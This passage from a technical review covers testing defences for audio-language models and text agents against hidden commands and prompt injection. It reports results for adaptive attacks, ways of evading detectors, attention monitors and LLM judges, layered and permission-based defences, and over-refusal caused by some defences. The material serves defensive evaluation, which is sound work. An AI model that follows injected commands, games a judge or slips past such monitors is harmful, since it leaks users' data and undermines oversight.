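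The table shows results for the evolutionary search on the agent tasks in AgentDojo. An attack counted as successful if the software recorded that the agent had carried out the attacker's task. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
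|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

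On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even without a defence. Any defence, including one that did nothing, would therefore have scored perfectly in a static test on that model.

The results for GPT-5 Mini suggest that some defences help a little. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, but the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. They believe a larger search budget would overcome this resistance. They also note that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so part of the difference may be chance.

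Tests of MELON show how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. MELON runs the model once with the user's request and once with a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On Llama 3.3 70B, attackers searching for texts that would get past it succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% when they had full knowledge of it. The informed attackers did better because they found texts that the model obeyed only when it wasn't writing a summary.

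On 29 scenarios that both the search and the human competitors attempted, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 tries, while at least one competitor succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the competitors, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario, while the search ran only once on each. Three competitors tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

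These success rates don't carry over directly to audio. Gradient attacks, which Nasr and colleagues found unreliable on text, work well on waveforms. But the evolutionary search tuned each attack to a known user task, which a hidden-command attacker usually can't see.

### Earlier failures with images and speech

Researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that supposedly withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which make a useful gradient hard to compute but leave the network just as easy to fool. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes. A processing step may have no usable gradient, randomness may change the gradient on every run, or a long chain of computations may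 make the gradient vanish or grow out of control.

Testing against adaptive attackers then became more common, but the tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences published at leading conferences. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a key lesson was to design an attack by hand for each defence instead of relying on automatic adaptation.

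Early defences for speech recognisers had similar problems. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) describes a detector based on compression and filtering whose developers claimed a high detection rate without testing it against an attacker who knew how it worked. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues ran such a test on their transcript-comparison detector and reported that it held up, but a later attack fooled it every time, which showed that their test had been too weak.

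### Describing the attacker

A test should begin with a written account of what the attacker knows, what they control and what resources they have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the weights and can compute gradients, attackers who see the model's output probabilities, and attackers who see only its answers. For a product built on an open audio-language model, a tester should assume that the attacker has the weights and knows how the defence works. If the developer plans to keep the detector's settings secret, the tester can run the attack with and without access to those settings to measure how much the secrecy helps.

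A defence needs separate tests against attackers who know the user's request and attackers who do not, because a perturbation made for a single known request may disturb the model's attention much less than one that must work across many requests.

The attacker's control depends on how many seconds of sound they can alter, how much they can change it, and whether it reaches the model as a file or through a microphone. Their budget is the computing time and the number of tries they get on the real system. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

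Using AudioHijack on a server with two graphics processors, Chen and colleagues took 32 minutes to alter fifteen seconds of a one-minute clip and 107 minutes for a ten-minute clip. A test that limits the attacker to an hour of computing would therefore be too lenient on the defence. With only 20 sample requests, attacks on Voxtral-Mini still succeeded at least 64% of the time for every kind of misbehaviour, judged by the model's behaviour.

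### Building the defence into the attack

The attack should then optimise against the whole defended system. WaveGuard, which compares transcripts of a clip before and after a distortion g, provides a clear example. To attack their own detector, Hussain and colleagues looked for a perturbation δ that produces the attacker's phrase both times:

minimise ℓ(x + δ) + ℓ(g(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is small when the recogniser outputs the attacker's phrase, x is the original recording and ε limits the size of the change. The full version also includes a penalty for loud perturbations. If both terms are small, the two transcripts match, so the detector does not flag the audio. For a detector that computes a score, the second term would be that score.

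Some distortions have no usable gradient. Hussain and colleagues first used a common shortcut that ignores the distortion when calculating the gradient. This broke two simple distortions but failed against linear predictive coding and reconstruction from frequency bands. If they had stopped there, these last two would have looked far stronger than they were. They then rewrote the two distortions so that they could compute gradients through them, and eventually broke both.

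A tester can look for signs of unusable gradients. One strong sign, described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that attackers without gradients succeed while attackers with gradients fail. Extra information shouldn't make an attacker weaker, so the gradients are probably misleading. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn that researchers had begun to treat a list of five such signs as a complete test. A defence can show none of them even when its results depend on obfuscated gradients.

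AudioHijack rarely hijacked SpeechGPT. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's small codebook, but they also had to estimate the gradient through that codebook, and a poor estimate could have contributed. A search that doesn't use gradients could help tell the two explanations apart.

### Defences that behave randomly

Popovic and colleagues found that defences that add random noise inside a network often get most of their apparent strength from obfuscated gradients. A fair attack averages over many random settings:

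minimise (1/M) · Σ_m ℓ(x + δ, m)

where m = 1, …, M are different draws of the random setting. The result should also be an average over many new draws. Hussain and colleagues instead gave their attacker an advantage by fixing the random numbers in one of WaveGuard's distortions, so that the attacker knew them exactly.

The number of tries also matters if an attacker can send the same recording several times. Suppose a randomised detector flags a recording 60% of the time. Over five independent tries, the chance that it misses the recording at least once is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, although the attacker would also set off three alarms on average.

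Language models add their own randomness because they usually pick each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Chen and colleagues raised it on Voxtral-Mini from the default of 0.7 to 1.3, and AudioHijack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Tool misuse lost reliability faster than other misbehaviour because a tool call has to follow an exact format. Testers should therefore use the same temperature as the actual product.

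### Other attackers and more effort

Gradient attacks on a waveform explore only small changes to a given recording. A person might instead speak the command in another language or hide it under music. Automated search can try many voices, edits and wordings without gradients. A good test includes human attackers and automated search as well as gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand and to release them in a form that others can easily attack.

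Testers should also increase the attacker's effort until the attack's success rate levels off. Hussain and colleagues did this by allowing louder perturbations. The table gives WaveGuard's AUC against their adaptive attacks on DeepSpeech, an older speech recogniser. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tended to score the attacks as less suspicious than harmless clips.

| Distortion | Initial limit on the change | Twice the limit | Eight times the limit |
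|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.11 | – | – |
| Resampling | 0.31 | – | – |
| Filtering | 0.45 | – | – |
| Linear predictive coding | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction from frequency bands | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

At the initial limit, the last two distortions looked robust. The attacker needed changes more than 25 times larger than those that fool an undefended recogniser to defeat them completely, and these changes were clearly audible. A developer learns much more from this result than from a single verdict of "broken" or "robust", because it shows how much stealth the attacker has to give up.

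Success can also level off because of the limits of the search method. In the text study, the evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 tries, yet people succeeded in scenarios where it had failed. When one method levels off, the tester should try another before concluding that the defence has held.

### New runs, voices, models and rooms

An attack that succeeds during optimisation can fail when the tester runs the model again. In their audit of frequency bands, Chen, Kim and colleagues made audio jailbreaks with perturbations half and twice the usual size. On 50 requests, these had success rates of 0.84 and 0.76 during optimisation, but 0.32 and 0.40 when the researchers reloaded everything and ran the model afresh. They didn't find the cause. If a tester measured the undefended model during optimisation and the defended one afterwards, a defence that did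 nothing would seem to halve the success rate.

A test should also use several voices. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov and colleagues had three synthetic voices read the same harmful requests. Jailbreaks with the three voices succeeded against Qwen2-Audio 76%, 80% and 82% of the time, counting any reply that agreed to the request as a success.

The choice of model can reverse a ranking of defences. In Jin and colleagues' static tests on Llama-Omni, AdvWave attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time against ALMGuard and 54.8% against added noise. On Lyra-Base, they succeeded 10.6% of the time against ALMGuard and 0.2% against noise. A language model judged the answers in both cases.

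Testers should try each attack both as a file and through a loudspeaker and microphone, because filters stopped Sadasivan and colleagues' noise much more easily after it was played aloud and recorded than when it came from the original file.

### Success, evasion and listeners in one measure

A hidden command does the most harm when the model obeys it, no detector flags it and no listener notices it. The best single measure is therefore the share of attempts that meet all three conditions:

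J = (1/N) · Σ_i S_i · E_i · U_i

For attempt i, S_i is 1 if the attack succeeds, E_i is 1 if it escapes detection, U_i is 1 if it goes unnoticed, and each is 0 otherwise. N is the number of attempts.

The share of attempts that succeed, escape detection and go unnoticed all at once has to be counted directly, because it can't be calculated from the three separate percentages. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 80 succeed, 30 escape detection and 70 go unnoticed. Multiplying the rates gives 17%, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 30%. It is 0% if only the weakest perturbations escape detection and those all fail to hijack the model. It is 30% if all 30 attempts that escape detection also succeed and go unnoticed.

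When Chen and colleagues tested the self-check, in which the model reviews its own answer, they counted an attack as successful only if the model misbehaved and the check missed it. For the attention monitor, they reported attack success and the monitor's recall separately, so the share of attacks that succeeded undetected can only be estimated.

Measuring U requires a listening test, which AudioHijack has not had. Listeners should hear altered and harmless recordings in random order, and some of the harmless ones should have real room echo. Without those, a tester can't tell whether listeners notice the attack or have become suspicious of echo.

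### False alarms and ordinary use

A detector's recall means little without its false positive rate. The developer should decide how many false alarms the service can tolerate, set the threshold on harmless recordings, and leave it unchanged while the attacker adapts. If a service receives 10,000 clips a day and its staff can check 10 false alarms, the false positive rate must be 0.1% or lower. The developer should report recall at that rate.

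Two defences with similar AUCs can perform differently at the thresholds a real service would use, because AUC also averages over thresholds it would not use. In WaveGuard's adaptive test, linear predictive coding and reconstruction from frequency bands had similar AUCs at the initial limit. Hussain and colleagues preferred reconstruction for a public service because it caught the most attacks at very low false positive rates.

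Tests of ordinary use should cover several tasks, because a defence can harm one much more than another. Jin and colleagues found that Self-Reminder, a warning in the prompt, only lowered Qwen2-Audio's score for answers to open questions about audio from 6.25 to 5.64 out of 10. But it raised the word error rate in transcription from 6.85% to 33.12%, probably because the model refused to transcribe some harmless speech.

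Testers should count over-refusals separately, using harmless requests that resemble attacks. For hidden commands, these could include a film scene where someone gives an order, a noisy recording from a large hall, and a request to transcribe every word. The defended model should answer all of them normally.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a defence stops all 100 attacks in a test. If the attack's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^100. The highest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is

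p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.030

If no attack succeeds in a test, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. A test with no successes in 100 attempts is therefore still compatible with a success rate of about 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. The same rule applies to false alarms. Hussain and colleagues' test set had 100 recordings, so even with a measured false positive rate of 0%, the true rate could be 3%, or 300 false alarms in 10,000 clips.

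Success rates above zero also need a confidence interval. Chen and colleagues sent 50 recordings per kind of misbehaviour to each commercial voice agent. Phishing worked on Voxtral-Small in 7 of 50 attempts (14%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 26%.

Repeated use of the same recordings makes the uncertainty larger. AudioHijack's 1,000 attempts on each model used only ten altered recordings, 100 times each. If some recordings work much better than others, 1,000 attempts provide less information than 1,000 separate recordings would. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent attempts:

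n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of attempts per recording and ρ is the correlation between attempts that share a recording. If ρ were 0.1, the 1,000 attempts would be worth only about 92 independent ones.

A confidence interval also accounts only for random variation in the results of the attack tested. Even a million failed attempts with one attack are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a better one.

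### Errors by automatic judges

Many tests use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes can shift the result considerably. Chen, Kim and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against 220 answers labelled by one of the researchers, who couldn't see which test condition each answer came from. They calculated the error rates from the 120 answers to attacked recordings. The researcher labelled 99 of these as jailbreaks, and the judge missed 13 of them, a rate of 0.131. The judge wrongly counted 2 of the other 21 as successes, a rate of 0.095.

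The true success rate can be estimated from the judge's figure and these two error rates:

true rate = (judged rate − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095 − 0.131)

In the full test of 520 requests, the judge reported a success rate of 0.767. The formula gives 0.672 / 0.774, or about 0.87, with a range of roughly 0.83 to 0.95 after accounting for uncertainty in the error rates. The judge therefore probably understated the attack's success rate.

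The same correction fails for other conditions. When Chen, Kim and colleagues deleted the perturbation's highest frequencies, the judged rate fell to about 0.05, which the formula would turn into a negative success rate. The judge evidently produced fewer false positives in that condition. A defence also changes a model's answers, so a tester needs human labels for answers from both the defended and the undefended model. Otherwise, a change in the judge's errors could look like protection.

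Even the corrected figure depends on a single person's labels. On a subset of 50 requests, a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a success rate of 0.64, compared with 0.76 from GPT-4o-mini. If the newer judge was right, the correction went in the wrong direction. At least two people should label the answers and discuss their disagreements.

Automated attackers can also learn to exploit a judge. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, because language models tend to echo repeated text. A higher score gained this way didn't show that the defence had failed, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

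A program can often check the result of a hidden command more reliably than a judge can. It can record whether the model called the email tool and with which address, and whether a particular link appeared in the answer. Judges are still necessary for vaguer outcomes such as disinformation or a change of personality.

### What attacks and defences cost

Two attacks with similar success rates can take very different amounts of time. In their May 2026 comparison of audio jailbreaks on ten open models, Feng and colleagues also measured how long each attack took. The last column below shows the average time per success, which is the time per request divided by the success rate. The times include how long a language model took to judge the answers.

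| Attack on undefended models | Success rate | Seconds per request | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request framed as fiction or role-play | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Jailbreak prompt spoken plainly | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Request buried in harmless material | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Best of 20 voices and speaking styles | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |
| Best of 20 edits to the sound | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |

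Trying 20 voices had the highest success rate, but framing the request as fiction took about a fifth of the computing time per success. A developer worried about casual misuse should give more weight to the fictional framing. The success rate matters more against a determined attacker, who won't be deterred by a minute of computing.

Response times can also make a defence look better than it is. For requests that all ten models answered, the average time was 6.3 seconds without a defence, 6.6 with the guard model VoiceShield and 4.5 with a warning prompt. But with the warning, all ten models answered 2 of the 200 requests, compared with 23 without it. The time saved came from shorter answers to those two requests. Evaluations therefore need to report speed together with over-refusal and answer quality.

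Feng and colleagues didn't test adaptive white-box attackers or sound played through the air, and the times they report depend on their hardware. Their comparison covers a defence's drawbacks better than its performance against the strongest attacks.

### Five test designs compared

WaveGuard's 2021 test comes closest to this protocol, but its adaptive attacks were run on a speech recogniser. Chen and colleagues later ran a trial on audio-language models, but with attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Liao and colleagues held back whole collections of jailbreaks when training AEGIS, which shows how it copes with unfamiliar attacks but not with attacks designed to defeat it. None of the five tests combined attack success, evasion and listeners' judgements in one measure.

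| Defence | What the attacker knew | Defence included in the attack? | Effort and range | Checks on ordinary use | Most important missing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention monitor, Chen and colleagues | The model's weights and that the monitor examines attention | Only indirectly, through a weaker pull on attention | One adaptive setting | Precision, but no fixed false positive rate | An attack on the detector's own score |
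| WaveGuard, Hussain and colleagues | Everything | Yes | Louder perturbations until every distortion failed | False positives on a set of 100 recordings | An adaptive attack on an audio-language model |
| ALMGuard, Jin and colleagues | Everything | Yes | One adaptive attack on one model | Transcription and answer quality | Adaptive search and human attackers on several models |
| SPIRIT, Djanibekov and colleagues | The undefended model's weights | No | Static attacks on two models, with defences tested on one | Transcription and answer quality, with patches from denoised audio | An attack on the denoiser and patches together |
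| AEGIS, Liao and colleagues | Nothing about the defence | No | Three fixed collections on six models | Over-refusal | Any adaptive attack, starting with one on the risk gate |

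## Combining defences and limiting what a hijacked model can do

A company can filter the audio, monitor the model's attention and check its answer, so that an attack has to get past all three defences. It can also limit the model's actions, so that any attack that gets through causes less damage.

### When a second detector helps

Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of attacks, and the system raises an alarm if either one flags a clip. If their errors are independent, 9% of attacks get past both (0.30 × 0.30). If both miss exactly the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing and 30% still get through. For two detectors with the same miss rate m,

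share missed by both = m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.30 and ρ = 0.5, about 20% of attacks get past both.

A service that acts on an alarm from either detector gets the false alarms of both. If each detector flags 2% of harmless clips, each produces 200 false alarms in 10,000 harmless clips. Together they produce about 396 if their errors are independent, and at most 400. The service could instead raise an alarm only when both detectors flag a clip. With independent errors, this would reduce the false alarms to 4 but let 51% of attacks through.

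The gain from a second detector can be small. On AudioHijack, the attention monitor missed 7% of ordinary attacks and the self-check missed 72%. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss 5%. False alarms per 10,000 clips would rise from about 190 to about 580, assuming a balanced test set for the monitor. The self-check would add almost nothing against forced refusals, which it rarely detects. Chen and colleagues tested each defence separately, so nobody knows how much their errors overlap.

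### Attacks that pass every layer

An adaptive attacker would look for one perturbation that evades every detector, so each extra detector adds a condition that the perturbation must meet. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to meet all the conditions at once.

An early study of image classifiers found that fooling combined defences could be quite easy. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors of altered images into a system that raised an alarm if any of them did. The detectors were a classifier trained on the images, a classifier trained on the network's inner layers, and a statistical test on the final hidden layer. The table shows how often attacks designed to fool one detector also fooled the others.

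| Attack designed against | Fools image classifier | Fools inner-layer classifier | Fools statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer classifier | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Statistical test | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The other two detectors caught about 80% of the attacks aimed only at the statistical test. He and colleagues then optimised attacks against all three detectors at once, by keeping the highest of the three scores below the alarm level. The average change to the image rose only from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18, and people still couldn't see it. Testing only the first kind of attack would therefore have overstated how well the detectors complement each other.

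*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a combination of detectors based on independent mechanisms is harder to evade than a stronger version of one detector. Having to evade several detectors makes the attacker's search harder, but the image results show that the added difficulty can be slight. Measuring it requires an attack on the whole combination.

No one appears to have published an adaptive test of a layered defence for an audio-language model. Luo and colleagues call for "Defense-in-Depth" architectures, and Chen and colleagues recommend complementary detection signals, but neither recommendation rests on such a test. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve text defences, but they attacked each one separately, so their results don't show whether a combination would hold.

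### Layered defences for text models

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported one of the more encouraging results in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They combined adversarial training with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. They attacked the models with TAP, a search in which a language model keeps rewriting an injected instruction. An attack counted as successful if the model passed on the user's passport number through a calendar tool.

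| Model and defence | TAP success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, undefended | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 with the warning | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 with adversarial training | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 with adversarial training and the warning | 6.2% |

The combination did best, but the warning probably provided most of the protection. The drop from 10.8% to 6.2% can't be credited to adversarial training alone, because the model also changed. The warning also has a drawback that the table doesn't show, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

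Adding more layers can also stop a system from working. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences for text agents, alone and in combinations of up to four, on AgentDojo, the collection of agent tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table's last column gives results for attacks designed with knowledge of the whole combination, with 100 attempts on each.

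| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Marked boundaries and a tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Action check and text cleaning | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% |
| Text marking, two cleaners and an action check | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% |

The four-layer system had a perfect record against fixed attacks largely because it hardly did anything. The researchers traced 30 of its 38 failures on ordinary tasks to defences interfering with each other. In one case from their wider study, a defence that marks untrusted text also marked a file's number, so the agent couldn't find the file. Keeping track of where the cleaned text came from raised the four-layer system's completion rate to 35%.

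The two extra layers brought no measurable benefit against tailored attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because each combination faced different attacks. On an undefended agent, the attacks written for the four-layer system succeeded in 14% of attempts, and those written for the boundary markers and tool filter in 18%.

A defensive layer seems to help more if it checks the system's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker tried to extract secrets from a model's prompt. An output filter alone stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. Combining layers that relied on the model's own behaviour still let some leaks through, though they were less serious than with any one of those layers alone. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) likewise attributes most of its layered system's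 advantage to a check on the response.

An output filter could stop a speech model from revealing a known secret or giving an unapproved web address, no matter how a recording had affected the model, but false claims would be harder to detect.

### Fewer tools and tighter permissions

A defence that only makes attacks less likely to succeed can fail if the attacker keeps trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Some system designers therefore assume that the attacker will sometimes control the model, and use ordinary software to limit the consequences.

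*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind these designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The simplest way to apply this is to remove tools the agent doesn't need. An assistant that names songs doesn't need to send email, and if it has no email tool, no perturbation can make it send any.

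An assistant with many uses can choose its tools for each request. The model first lists the tools that the task requires, and software disables the rest. With audio, the model has to make this list before it receives the recording, or an altered recording could influence the list. The method fails if the attacker wants a tool that the user's task needs, such as the email tool when the user asks for a summary by email.

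Software can then check the details of each call, such as the recipient. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, show how much depends on these checks. They tried 33 effective variants of unauthorised tool calls against four sets of rules:

- a list of permitted tools let 27 through;
- simple checks on the details of each call let 18 through;
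- stricter checks let 6 through;
- permissions limited to what the user's task required let 1 through.

The researchers also tested the task-limited permissions with two small open text models, using static attacks. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attempts respectively, but the software allowed an unauthorised action in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The protection did not require the model to recognise the attack.

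A perturbation can lower the score of a detector that examines the recording or the model's activations, but it can't change a rule that forbids email to unknown addresses. The attacker has to find an allowed action that serves their purpose, or a mistake in the rule.

### Keeping recordings separate from commands

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea to the whole task. One model plans the task without seeing any untrusted data, while another processes the data without access to tools. Suppose a user types "Summarise this recording and email the summary to Anna." Adapted to audio, the design would work like this:

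1. The planning model reads only the typed request and writes a short program that opens the recording, has it summarised and emails the result to Anna.
2. An audio-language model with no tools processes the recording and returns a summary.
3. Ordinary software stores the summary and labels it as coming from the recording. The planning model can refer to the summary by name but never reads it.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks the recipient and the label against a policy.

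One of AudioHijack's target responses begins by agreeing to list the user's calendar events and send them to the attacker. In an ordinary agent, those words can lead to the tool calls that do this. Here they would only become part of the summary, because the program has no step that reads the calendar. The recording can't add a step or replace Anna's address.

Labels can also control which data leave the system. The software records who may read each item, and allows a text made from several items to go only to people who may read all of them:

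readers(new text) = readers(item 1) ∩ readers(item 2) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means the people in both sets. If Anna and the user may read the recording but only the user may read the calendar, then only the user may read a text that combines them, and the software won't email it to Anna. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a sandbox that only restricts which services an agent can reach is weaker, because if it permits email at all, an injected command can send private data in a plausible-looking email.

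The guarantee covers actions but doesn't ensure that the content is true. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. A hidden instruction in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change the message. The guarantee also depends on the policy being right and the software having no faults. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from full Python make it hard to establish strong guarantees about data flow.

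Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness differ widely. According to Aljumaily and colleagues' summary, it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. In *DefenseComposer*'s tests, it completed 30% of tasks and used 4.86 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which completed 80%. Different models and implementations may explain part of the gap. During attacks, CaMeL made no tool calls that could change anything outside the system. This measure also counts legitimate calls, so the perfect result partly reflects the agent's failure to do what the user asked.

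All of these results come from text agents, and speech makes the separation harder. CaMeL needs a trusted request. A typed request beside an uploaded file meets this condition, but in voice chat the request and a hidden command can arrive through the same microphone. If someone asks about a song that is playing in the room, the planning model receives some of the song along with the question.

A product could take commands only while the user holds down a button, or pass the planning model a transcript instead of the sound. An attack might corrupt the transcript, so the product could show the transcribed request on screen before acting on it. This check would slow the conversation, and the newest voice models don't always wait for a speaker to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes models that listen and respond continuously.

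Software can also limit what the model that processes the recording returns. If the user asks which language a speaker is using, the software can accept only a name from a list of languages. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, but couldn't insert a link or an instruction. Summaries and transcripts can't be restricted this way, so the software has to treat them as untrusted text wherever it uses them.

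### Approval by the user

AudioHijack's tests measured the effect of asking for confirmation only by accident, in a task that involved reading the user's calendar and then emailing it. Voxtral-Mini produced the attacker's exact target text 89% of the time but completed both steps only 59% of the time, because it often asked for confirmation first. Ultravox completed both steps 95% of the time and Phi-4-Multimodal 83%.

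Voxtral-Mini's habit of asking first reduced the damage but is no safeguard, since the attack still worked in most attempts. An attacker might also optimise the perturbation so that the model skips the question. Software outside the model should ask for approval instead, and make the tool call only if the user approves. It should show the actual recipient and content, because a hijacked model could describe the email misleadingly. A button is safer than voice approval, since a recording containing the word "yes" might also approve the action.

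People also make mistakes, and an attacker can exploit this by triggering many approval requests. If a user rejects 90% of malicious requests and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A limit of three requests per task would reduce it to 27%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, in which case both figures are too low.

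Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this problem with a model that always obeyed the attacker and kept asking for approval. When human review was the only defence, the attacker eventually carried out a severe action in every run, and still did so in 92.6% of runs when the reviewer never tired. When the model's permissions were limited to its task, the attacker never carried out a severe action, and human review reduced the remaining harm by 62%. The results support using approval as an extra layer, but they don't predict how real users would behave, because the reviewer was a formula with assumed error rates.

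Frequent questions would also make a voice assistant tiresome, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that are hard to undo or that send data to someone new.

### Harm that needs no tools

Five of AudioHijack's six kinds of misbehaviour involve no tools, so a model without any permissions can still be made to show a malicious link or refuse to help. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the attacks that still worked under the strictest permissions were similar, such as putting a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write.

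Links are the easiest of these to control. An application can remove any web address that doesn't come from a trusted source, or display it without making it clickable. This also blocks one way of stealing data, because a web address can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

False statements and refusals are harder to defend against. A product could send the recording to a second model from a different family and compare the answers, since AudioHijack transfers poorly between families. The models would need different audio encoders, because the attack can carry over between models that share one. Two accurate summaries can also differ, so the comparison works best for questions with short answers. For important decisions, the user can listen to the relevant part of the recording, though this loses much of the convenience of an assistant.

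### What developers say they do

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini is the most detailed account from a developer of the systems discussed here. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with responses that carried out the user's original request. This is closer to what a user needs during an attack than training the model to refuse. They consider the training necessary but not enough on its own, and recommend combining it with system designs such as CaMeL. Deployed versions of Gemini have further safeguards that were not part of the tests.

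The report also shows that a developer who tested a new model only with old attacks could have overestimated its progress. Attacks optimised on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks made for Gemini 2.5 reached 94.6% in the calendar test. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and Hou and colleagues found the same for commands inserted in audio. Shi and colleagues tested mostly text and left audio to future work.

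Developers keep giving voice models more abilities. In *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), OpenAI promotes voice models that can take action in real time. In its GPT-Live card from July 2026, OpenAI says it trained the models to respond safely. Google DeepMind (2026) reports safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. General safety training and testing are weak evidence of protection against hidden commands, because the content of these commands is often harmless.

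Some developers acknowledge that unwanted sound can affect their models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* says that its live translation model is designed to filter out background noise but may not ignore all background audio. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, as quoted by ConductAtlas, reported anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and poor sound quality made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. Both statements concern ordinary sound, which is much easier to withstand than a perturbation computed to control the model's answer.
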